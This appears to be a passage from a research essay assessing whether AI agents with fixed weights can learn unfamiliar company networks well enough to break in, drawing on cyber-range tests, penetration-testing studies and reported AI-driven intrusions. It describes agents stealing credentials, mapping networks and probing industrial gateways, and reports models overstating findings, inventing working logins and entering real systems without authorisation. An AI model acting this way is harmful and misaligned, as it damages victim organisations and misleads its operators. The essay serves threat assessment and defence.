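For facts, the best controlled comparison found that reading often works better than further training, whereas the objection from learning on the job assumes that an agent would learn a workplace better if its weights could change. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new information either by putting it in the context window or by fine-tuning the model on it, which means training the model further so that its weights change.

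One set of facts described fictional celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. The model was then tested on the reverse, naming the film's director. With the facts in the context window, it was almost always right. After plain fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it favored names that had appeared as answers in training. An agent on a network often has to reverse facts too. For example, a file may record that server A sends its backups to server B, but the agent needs to know which servers depend on B.

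Reading also did much better on simple syllogisms. It had a smaller advantage on a larger set of connected facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones, and almost no advantage when the model had to infer everything about a category from a single fact. For the largest collections, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the window, because the model performed worse as the text grew longer.

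However, fine-tuning matched reading, and in many cases beat it, when Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents and write out what followed from them, then trained on those inferences as well. This takes extra preparation, while an agent can use a file as soon as it opens it.

Training can also make a model better at reading. The AllSpark Team changed the names and numbers in public documents so that models could not answer questions about them from memory. Training a fairly small model on about 10,000 examples built from these documents, and then rewarding it for good answers, raised its CL-bench score from 13.7% to 24.6%. It had not seen the CL-bench texts in training, so its general skill at using unfamiliar documents had improved. A developer can train this skill before release, and the model can then use it in every network it enters while its weights stay fixed.

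Keeping history in the context window also compares well with other ways to retain information without retraining. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a separate test despite the similar name, compares agents that keep their whole history in the window with agents that use a notepad or an automatic memory system. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the test, an agent that kept its whole history and ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, although the leading scores were close. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that keeping recent history in the window beat several purpose-built memory systems.

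### Facts that depend on one another

Folder permissions on a network illustrate the LessWrong sequence's concern that models cope badly with interrelated detail. Whether an account can open a folder may depend on its membership of a group, which belongs to another group, whose rights depend on a setting stored elsewhere. A model could quote all of these facts correctly and still be wrong about whether the account can open the folder.

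Early in 2026, the evidence supported the sceptics. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of original games with no instructions or stated goals, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March, humans scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models could often identify which action had caused a change but drew the wrong general rule from it. Some mistook the game for one from their training data, and some finished a level without learning how the game worked.

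OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher in September. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with an OpenAI scaffold that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from how the scaffolds handled its context. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

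This is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn how an unfamiliar system works by testing it. It also suggests that models may cope with interrelated facts by replacing many observations with a few rules. But people designed the games to have rules that a player could discover, whereas a company network has years of exceptions that follow no rule. Developers also had more than five months to train models on similar games, so some of the improvement may be better general skill at exploring, which would help an intruder just as much.

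Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests learning over a longer period. A model plays an obscure wilderness board game ten times, and only the last two games count. The scaffold compacts the context several times per game, so the model has to write down a specific lesson to be sure of keeping it. Its position is close to that of Patel's saxophone students, who have only written advice to go on. When Epoch AI launched the test in July 2026, models barely improved with practice. By October, in one version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the 21 objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. Written advice now helps models play a complicated strategy game, though Patel may still be right that it doesn't work for the saxophone.

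An outside audit in July found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI reports that more capable models have since taken better notes, and it thinks a more elaborate scaffold might help models learn more.

Software projects resemble networks more closely, because a change to one file can break others far away. *StateHarness* (Zhang, 2026) presents a scaffold that has a coding agent record its findings, its unfinished work and the connections it discovers between files. It also searches for other parts of the project that a change might affect. On a test of changes that run through many files, the agent fully completed 35.3%, up from 29.4%. On a series of linked bug fixes, its success rate rose from 35.1% to 39.5%, but it also broke more working features. An intruder's agent that made the same kind of mistake might change the right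 setting on one server but cut off a service on another, which the staff would notice.

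## Tests of AI agents on networks they had never seen

A model answering questions about an invented legal code only has to use a text it is given. An agent on a network also has to find the material, decide what to read and act on it for hours. Researchers test this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence, and occasionally on real systems.

In most of these tests, the agent starts with an objective and almost no knowledge of the target, so if it succeeds, it must have learned what it needed during the test. Failures are harder to interpret. An agent may fail because it read the network's records poorly or because it lacked skill at attacking, and only the first kind of failure counts against premise 3, that a model can read a network's records and act on them.

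### Ranges with a planted route

In 2025, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested six language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, one of them modelled on the breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax. They told each model little more than the scenario and the goal. Working alone, none of the models completed an attack, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 stole any files. The researchers then added Incalmo, a toolkit that converts a model's plan into the commands that carry it out. Anthropic reports that models using Incalmo fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised another four.

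The models had apparently lacked the general skill of turning plans into working commands. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers wrote some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, so the tools may have included a little knowledge of the targets.

By 2026 the best models could manage without such a toolkit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had built a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. Its designers built in a 32-step attack route, from reconnaissance to data theft, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the route in three of ten attempts and averaged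 22 steps. No model had finished it before. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts and also solved a range that simulates industrial controls.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot has since released the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. On average it reached step 17. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. GLM-5.2, which the two agencies considered the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June, averaged 11.

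Ten attempts are too few to compare success rates. Two equally good models could, by chance, show a gap as wide as three in ten against six in ten about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps is more informative, and it differs greatly between models. Every model faced the same network with the same planted route, so most of that difference must come from what each model and its scaffold could do.

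The order of the steps gives some idea of which abilities weaker models lack. Reconnaissance comes first, then stealing credentials and moving between machines. Later steps require more specialist knowledge and include reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and tampering with the system that builds the company's software. A model that stops at step 17 has presumably already found its way around part of the network. Kimi K3 also had one of the better published scores on CL-bench, the test of learning from supplied texts, so weak reading probably doesn't explain its whole deficit. But the later steps also need longer sequences of actions, which give a model more chances to lose track of what it has found.

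Designers who plant a route through a range and want it to be solvable have to leave the necessary clues where an intruder can find them. Nobody does this on a real network, so an intruder can learn about the target more easily on such a range.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range without a planted attack route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range was built to test whether models can discover and exploit a path on their own through a company network whose security design has been reviewed by experts. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its architecture.

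*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a company network with three separate directories, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run software that automatically blocks suspicious behaviour. Each agent started on a computer with standard security tools and a connection to the network, but had no login for the company's systems. AISI gave the agents only their objective, which was to take control of the research division's Windows machines by recovering the stored form of the main administrator's password.

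The agents also had no internet access, so this test separates general skill from knowledge of the target better than most other tests do. The agents couldn't look up a manual or a known flaw. They had to rely on their weights and the tools on the starting machine for general skill, and on the network itself for knowledge of the target.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on December 1. All three models came from OpenAI.

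| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median run used 73.1 million tokens, many times what a context window holds. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would succeed twelve times in a row about once in 20 tries, so GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail sometimes despite its twelve straight successes. But chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between its results and those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

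The Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and combining what they learned on different systems. When no existing tool worked, they built or repaired one. They drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of network protocols and operating systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

The agents had to do more than read records, because AISI had planted no route and so no file on the network could have described one. An agent that guesses how a service will respond, tries it and notes the result has produced new knowledge about the target, which it can use for the rest of the run without any change to its weights. The agents also had to combine facts from several systems, which sceptics expected to be a weak point of learning in the context window.

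Zero Energy is less useful for testing whether an agent can learn from documents. It has no real users and none of the old servers, forgotten accounts and half-finished projects that build up over the years, so it presumably has few of the chat messages, help-desk tickets and procedures that Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider searched. The range mainly tests whether an agent can list what is on a network and experiment with it.

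Clutter would have made the network harder to understand, although it might also have offered easier ways in. The range is small and has no cloud services, and AISI notes that few organisations today run everything on their own premises. These differences are the most serious limit on what Zero Energy shows about learning a network, because there is less to learn about a tidy network and its rules have fewer exceptions.

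The absence of human defenders matters almost as much. The range had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, so the agents could keep experimenting without human interruption. Fifteen hours of trial and error on hardened services would probably stand out more than reading files that an account is allowed to open, which looks much like normal work. A security team might have ended many of the runs before the agent had learned enough.

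A misconfigured router also gave the models more access than AISI had intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares the effect to starting with a foothold, and says the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately. The mistake makes Zero Energy weaker evidence that models can break in from outside. It weakens the reply less, because the reply concerns what an intruder can learn after getting in.

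Some of the remaining limits made the network easier to attack. One of Microsoft's protections for credentials was off because it worked badly in a simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter restrictions on high-risk security work. However, AISI describes the results as a floor and expects that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them.

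### Real systems

To test agents on a cluttered network, researchers have to use systems that people work with. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for weaknesses in the institute's research platform. The staff used a staging copy, which has the same design and defences as the live platform but no real data. They tried several models and three methods. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the platform's private source code. In the second, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see. In the third, a security researcher steered the model and approved each action.

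The code review was the purest test of reading, and it produced the most reports that looked serious but also the most false alarms. An experienced engineer who knew the codebase found that many of the flaws were milder than the model had suggested or impossible to exploit in practice. The team had accepted some of them as trade-offs and had dealt with others in parts of the code that the model had not checked.

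When the model missed a protection elsewhere in the code, it could have read that code, so the mistake counts against premise 3. When the team had made a deliberate trade-off, its reasons may never have been written down, so better reading might not have helped. This method was the easiest to start but needed the most human work, because senior engineers spent so much time sorting the reports.

The other two methods, which let the model try things on the running platform, did better. Both uncovered a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other people's data in five steps. One model found this chain for less than £150 in tokens. Like Joyce's hackers, the model had found something about the system that its engineers did not know. They could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

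The contrast suggests that testing can replace some of an engineer's familiarity. An agent doesn't need to know why a setting exists if it can check whether the setting stops it. False alarms also matter less to an intruder, who can drop attempts that fail, than to a defender, who has to investigate every report. But failed attempts can be detected: although a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, a more advanced one noticed some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

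A university network is much less orderly than AISI's platform, which a single team had designed as one system. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. They ran several AI agents on the network and hired ten professional testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, to do the same work. Each human tester had a student's level of access and up to ten hours. Each flaw's score combined its severity with the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it.

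The best agent came second with 95.2 points, behind the best human at 111.4 and ahead of the next best at 90.0. Two of its 11 reports were invalid, whereas eight of the ten people made no invalid reports. The agent ran on ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers wrote, in which a supervising model assigns work to helper agents. The scaffold keeps notes and a task list, and periodically summarises progress and clears the context window so that the agent can continue for many hours.

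Lin and colleagues showed that an agent built on models from 2025, all now several generations old, could learn enough about a large and untidy network in ten hours to compete with skilled professionals who had the same amount of time. The professionals were also new to the network, and none had more than a few days on it, so the result does not address the objection from learning on the job, which concerns someone who has spent months in a place.

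Nobody in the study learned more than a fraction of the network. Most of the testers found two particular flaws, but nearly every other flaw was reported by only one or two people. Yet each of the ten testers found at least one flaw that gave control of a machine at system or administrator level. This partly supports premise 4, that an intruder can do serious harm without long familiarity, although control of a single machine is only a step towards serious harm. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

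ARTEMIS made some mistakes that a person using a browser would have avoided. It reported that default passwords had worked because the server returned a success code, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Working in text was sometimes an advantage, though. On one old server, the management page used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to load it. The human testers gave up, but ARTEMIS got in. In both cases, people and agents had access to the information they needed, but only one of them could use it.

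### Skill or knowledge of the target

Models that start with the same information perform very differently on the same network. This suggests that a lack of general skill limits today's agents more than ignorance of the target does. The results for the two Astra models fit this well. Both solved Zero Energy on every attempt, but the newer one took only about a third as long.

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is more complicated, because Sol is competent at basic techniques. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra on short, separate tasks. Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks and Sol in 94%. The two were almost level at evading detection, but Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, against Sol's 85%. Small differences on single steps can add up over a long attack, but Sol may also have lacked the ability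 to carry out long research on an unfamiliar system. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, even though it had succeeded in every attempt on a range that AISI had hardened. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations used different standards for hardening.

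If Sol did fail at research, the distinction between skill and target knowledge becomes less sharp, because forming a hypothesis about a server, testing it and combining the result with an earlier one is a way of learning the target. Some models are much better at this than others, so Sol may have failed because it lacked the general skill needed to learn the network. OpenAI closed the gap about two months after Sol by releasing a better model with frozen weights. This matters more for the objection, because it shows that the model's weights did not need to change during the attack.

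The scaffold also affects how much a model can learn on a network. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in three scaffolds that completed the test:

| Scaffold | Running time counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CyAgent | Just under 2 hours | 19.4 |
| Codex | Under 20 minutes | 38.6 |
| ARTEMIS | 10 hours | 53.2 |

ARTEMIS made little difference on puzzles confined to a single machine, where GPT-5 solved 48.6% with it and 45.9% with CyAgent. Its advantage appeared on the large network, where an agent has to remember what it has found and decide where to go next. Persistence explains only part of the gap, since Codex did better than CyAgent in much less time. Incalmo, which had worked well on the networks it was designed for, found nothing at the university. It follows a rigid plan and got stuck early in reconnaissance. A poor result may therefore reflect the program that manages the agent's knowledge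 of the target rather than the limits of the model's weights.

One part of the study varied what the agent knew. The researchers chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then had the GPT-5 version look for each one again with five different levels of hint. The least informative hint named only the machine. According to the paper's table, the agent found the right flaw in seven of 12 attempts with the three fuller levels of hint, but in only one of eight with the other two. (The paper's text differs from its table on two of the attempts at one flaw, and by the text the totals would be eight of 12 and none of eight.) The model was the same throughout, so a sentence or two about the target made a large difference.

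Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent could exploit flaws well enough but had trouble recognising them. The hints made up for that weakness, so knowledge of the target and general skill can partly replace each other. An agent that was better at recognising flaws would have needed less help. The hints also provided more than ordinary familiarity with the target would, because they came from people who already knew the answer, whereas even a long-serving administrator may not know that a server has a flaw.

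### The missing experiment

Comparing models that start with the same information can show that skill matters. To measure how much familiarity would add, researchers would instead have to run the same model on the same network with and without earlier experience of it.

Lin and colleagues think the winner at the university, whom they call P1, progressed faster because of extensive reconnaissance from outside before the ten hours began. This fits premise 1, that intruders need knowledge of the target, but P1 was one person and may simply have been the best tester. The head start also came from looking over the network in advance, which a frozen-weight model could also do.

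The other observation comes from RAND, an American research organisation. It had earlier given hacking puzzles to novices and to more technical people, who had up to eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. They almost never solved the harder puzzles, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to Anthropic's coding agent, running on its Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge. One model found progress that another model had left on the target and used it to save time and money.

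The second model used something the first had left behind, without any change to its own weights. If this was information, such as a file of results, it is a small example of experience passing through written records, which Patel doubts is possible. But the first model may instead have left working access or a finished tool, which would have saved the second just as much effort without teaching it anything about the machine. In either case, the practical lesson that Sperisen and colleagues draw still applies, that an organisation that only partly cleans up after one intruder may make the next intrusion quicker and cheaper.

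A proper experiment would compare at least four versions of the same agent:

- one that starts fresh;
- one that starts with its own notes from an earlier week on the network;
- one whose developers have trained it further on the records of that week, so that its weights have changed;
- one that starts with equally long notes from a different network.

The last version is a control. If notes from elsewhere helped as much as notes on this target, they would be improving the agent's general skill, not its knowledge of the target. Between the first week and the test, the researchers would have to change the passwords, close the route the agent had used and move the data it was looking for. Otherwise, an agent that already knew the network could repeat its old attack. They would also have to reset every machine between runs so that no agent could use anything another had left behind.

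Testing the objection requires the third version. Patel claims that notes cannot replace experience that has gone into the brain, so he should expect further training to work much better than notes. If the two worked equally well, the objection would lose most of its force for intrusion, even if it still held for learning the saxophone.

The test also needs a model and range that leave room for the results to change. GPT-6.2 Astra already solves Zero Energy every time, so familiarity could not raise its success rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol might fail whatever it knew. Kimi K3 gets about halfway through The Last Ones on average, so its results could improve or worsen. The researchers would probably need several dozen runs of each version, because with only ten, chance could account for all but the largest differences. A typical Zero Energy run cost $168, so 40 runs of each of the four versions would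 cost about $27,000, not including the further training.

A comparison of success rates would also need to account for time. If an agent familiar with a network took five hours to succeed and an agent new to it took 15, unfamiliarity would delay the intruder by only ten hours. That is little protection when, by Mandiant's count, the median intruder goes undetected for two weeks. The objection would be much stronger if new agents kept failing, however long they had, on a network where familiar ones succeeded.

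## Intrusions by AI agents into real organisations

Real organisations have the clutter that simulated networks lack, and some have staff watching for intruders. But nobody controls the conditions of a real intrusion, and the people who publish an account of one usually have a stake in it. This section compares the cases by what the agents learned about the target after the intrusion began, what material they learned it from, and what people supplied.

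| Case | What the agents learned about the target | From what | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked espionage, 2025 | Layout, accounts, which logins opened what, where data sat | Listings, configurations, databases, trying logins | Targets, instructions, approval of major steps |
| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | Which server led towards industrial equipment | Listings, a login page, the maker's documents | The target and an order to survey the network |
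| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic, October 2026 | A way into IT, sales and personnel systems | Unclear | Unclear |
| 44-agent campaign, mostly in Japan, October 2026 | Weaknesses at 19 or more organisations | Testing their systems | The attack platform and probably the targets |
| Five Swiss cases, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Companies that run models and victims of intrusions each observe only part of what happened, which limits how well they can answer these questions. The company can read the instructions people gave the model, but it sees the victim's network only through the model's work. The victim sees what happened on its own machines, but often has to guess whether a person or a program chose each action.

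Some of the best evidence comes from attackers' mistakes. The security company Trend Micro learned how one group had been attacking Latin American governments and businesses because the group had left data exposed on its own server. More careful attackers leave less to find, so the known cases may understate what skilled groups do with agents. But attackers don't announce their failures, and victims have little reason to report failed attacks, which makes agents look more reliable than they are.

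### Learning a network from the inside

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. To get Claude to cooperate, the group's members claimed to be security professionals testing defences.

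Inside one victim's network, without human guidance, Claude found internal services, mapped the network and identified important systems, including databases. It collected logins from several victims, including some stored in configuration files, and worked out which services each login opened and what access it gave. At a technology company, it searched databases for proprietary information and sorted what it found by likely intelligence value.

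Claude also kept detailed notes on the services, logins and data it had found, while the scaffold kept track of how far each attack had got. An intrusion could therefore stop and resume over several days without anyone having to reconstruct it, and one operator could hand it to another. Written notes were enough here for a model with fixed weights to continue a half-finished intrusion, although Patel doubts that written advice can replace experience.

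Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database's contents, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. People did less of the work but made key decisions. They chose the targets, and may have known a good deal about them already. They also decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen logins, and which data to take. Those decisions require the most local judgment, because they depend on what might alert the defenders and what is worth stealing. The campaign is therefore much stronger evidence that Claude could gather knowledge about a target than that it could decide by itself how to use it.

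Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of its report, because the company named no victims. Its motives are mixed, since the report is embarrassing but also advertises what Claude can do. Independent researchers had found agents relatively ineffective at automating attacks. The low success rate is easier to believe, although it doesn't show how many attacks failed because the agent misunderstood the target and how many because the defences were good.

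The intruder in the second case seems to have known much less. In January 2026, someone broke into the office network of the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility, as part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help investigate the utility breach. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly attack scripts that AI had written. Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models turned the stolen data into structured Spanish text.

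The intruder, who showed no real knowledge of industrial equipment, asked Claude to survey the office network. Within hours, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between office computers and the systems that monitor and control a plant. Nobody had told it to look for one. Claude identified the gateway's purpose, rated it an important target and began looking for a way in.

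This took both general skill and target knowledge. Claude could have known from its training what such gateways do, and it also read the manufacturer's documents. It then listed what was on the network and learned that this utility had a gateway and which server it was on. An intruder who didn't know what the product was might have overlooked the same entry.

Claude had learned where to go by reading, but it then got stuck at the gateway's login page, which asked for a single password. It put together a list of likely passwords from factory settings and details about the utility, but none worked. If anyone at the utility had written the password down, as some victims of Lapsus$ and similar groups had, Claude either didn't find it or didn't recognise it. Dragos found no sign that the intruder ever reached the industrial systems.

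Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for working inside the network and revised it throughout the intrusion as parts failed or succeeded. The agent could therefore get better at this intrusion while the model's weights stayed the same. But some of the revisions were probably ordinary bug fixes that would have helped on any network, and these would count as general skill.

This is stronger evidence than the espionage report in one respect, because Dragos worked from the intruder's own files and doesn't sell the model. Dragos does sell monitoring for industrial networks, and it recommends such monitoring in the same article. But it also warns against hype. At the time, Dragos had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and it thought the models offered no new ways to attack industrial equipment.

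These two cases come closest to showing an agent working out an unfamiliar organisation by itself. In both, people chose the organisation and started the agent, which then found out what was on the network and which parts mattered.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's defunct cost-cutting office, entered Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral told Anthropic about the intrusion. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Washington Post, the agents had been running for less than 12 hours when they got in through flaws in other companies' administration and sales software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

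Anthropic agreed that the agents had got in but disputed how much it mattered. It said they had reached a limited set of information from its IT, sales and personnel systems, and no source code, model weights or conversations between users and Claude. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the companies also disputed whether the test was legitimate. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, under which it pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. The points on which the two companies agree are the most reliable, because Cathedral, as a startup, benefits if the breach looks serious, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor.

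The two sides don't agree on anything that shows how much the agents learned about Anthropic. Human intruders have learned a lot from chat messages, but even if the agents could open such records, neither side's public account shows that they used them to get further.

The agents may not have needed to know much about Anthropic to get in. Many companies use the same business software, so an agent that knows how a product tends to fail can use that knowledge against the product's other customers. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, told the press that connecting outside applications to company systems is already a huge problem for everyone.

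The case is more informative about defenders, which the ranges did not include. Crónica Viva quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. By then the agents had already reached salaries and internal messages. An alert security team may therefore stop an agent before it learns a network thoroughly, but too late to protect everything on the network.

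### Looking for unlocked doors

Many of the attacks that became public in autumn 2026 required much less understanding of the victim. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, examined three servers attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a different role for AI in each.

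On the first server, a platform divided the work among 44 agents, from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing reports. In a short period in October, it tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, though it did not necessarily break into all of them. It produced a report on each organisation in the same format, with an index of the evidence. The agents mainly learned which weaknesses each target's systems had, which is among the easiest things to learn about a target.

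On the second server, a person led the attacks and used a language model to speed up planning and building tools. In a 24-day campaign, this attacker broke into a mapping server that still had its default login, and stole land and business records, email data and more logins. The third server belonged to an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January and apparently used AI only to write tools.

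Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not Only ARTEX", 2026), whose title refers to another AI attack tool, concludes that attackers still get in as they always have, through outdated systems and faulty settings exposed to the internet. TrendAI told The Hacker News that AI had given attackers more workers, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

The Swiss cases probably belong in the same group, but the evidence is limited. In late November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded, including two of the three against operators of critical infrastructure, and that no major disruption followed. Two days earlier, the agency had announced that every attack then known to it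 had succeeded, and it didn't explain the change. It may have learned of a failed attack in those two days.

The victims came forward voluntarily, and nobody has named them or the attackers, so all three questions remain unanswered for the individual cases. For example, a breach at an infrastructure operator could mean that an agent reached the controls of a power station or that it read office email.

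The agency did say that such agents often scan for known flaws that the owner hasn't fixed, and that they usually change methods when defences respond. Changing methods requires a little learning about the target, because the agent has to notice that something blocked it. Italy's national response team, which observed some attacks directly, reported that agents had broken into a large number of systems within a few hours by combining software flaws, bad settings and stolen logins. To combine these, an agent has to know something about how they fit together on a particular network, but at that speed it probably learns very little about each network.

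Investigators in Japan found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks, and most of them hosted AI tools for finding weaknesses and stealing configuration files (The Straits Times, *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks*, 2026). Even a routine campaign may therefore collect information that attackers can use for a more thorough intrusion later.

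These campaigns mostly show AI doing routine work faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, also described old weaknesses such as default passwords and logins left in stored code. The agency says the attacks are now faster, more persistent and cheaper. The campaigns are poor evidence that a model can learn an organisation by reading, although an intruder who only has to try a default password doesn't need to learn much about the organisation.

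### Mistakes about the target

In the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. Anthropic reports that it claimed to have logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some of these mistakes are easier to correct than others. An agent can test a login, and if it is false, the result is a failed attempt and perhaps an alert. Overrating a document is harder to notice, because nothing on the network will show the agent that it is wrong. The smash-and-grab groups made a similar mistake. A false finding could also persist if the agent saved it in its notes and treated it as established in a later session. If agents believe their own inventions, defenders may be able to mislead them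 by planting false information.

The model in that campaign is now more than a year old, and newer ones may invent less. But in 2026, some of Anthropic's models still made a more basic mistake about their targets when they attacked real organisations during what should have been exercises. After OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its agents had entered the AI company Hugging Face's servers without authorisation, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents involving real systems.

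In one of them, according to Securonix's *Episode II*, Claude mistook a real company's web domain for a fictional one and got into a database. In another, it scanned thousands of live servers and came close to exploiting a flaw before it recognised that the network was real and stopped. This shows that a model can correct a false assumption about its target from what it finds there, though Claude did so only after the scan. An error rate can't be calculated from three incidents in 141,006 runs, because most runs may never have come near a real system.

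## Networks that hold more than a context window

An agent can act only on the text in its context window, and a large organisation has far more text than any window can hold. This is the simplest objection to premise 3 (that a model can read a network's records and act on them). An agent that could understand the file that matters may still fail because it never opened the file or because the contents have dropped out of its window.

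### How much there is to read

Suppose a company has 2,000 machines, and describing the software, settings, accounts and permissions of each one takes 20,000 tokens. The descriptions total 40 million tokens. A million company documents averaging 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, would add another billion. An agent with a one-million-token window would have to fill it 40 times to read the descriptions and 1,000 times to read the documents.

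Real networks can be larger. The university where the ARTEMIS agent competed with professional testers had about 8,000 machines. The sizes per machine and per document are guesses, but even if both were ten times too high, the machine descriptions would fill four context windows and the documents would fill 100. Stolen data offers a rough check on the document estimate. Lapsus$ and similar groups reportedly copied 50 terabytes from one government agency. Most of that was probably not readable text, but if only one byte in 10,000 was, the text would come to 1.25 billion tokens at about four bytes per token.

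No person could read all this either. In its estimates, Epoch AI assumes that a person reads about 30,000 tokens a day, or roughly three research papers.

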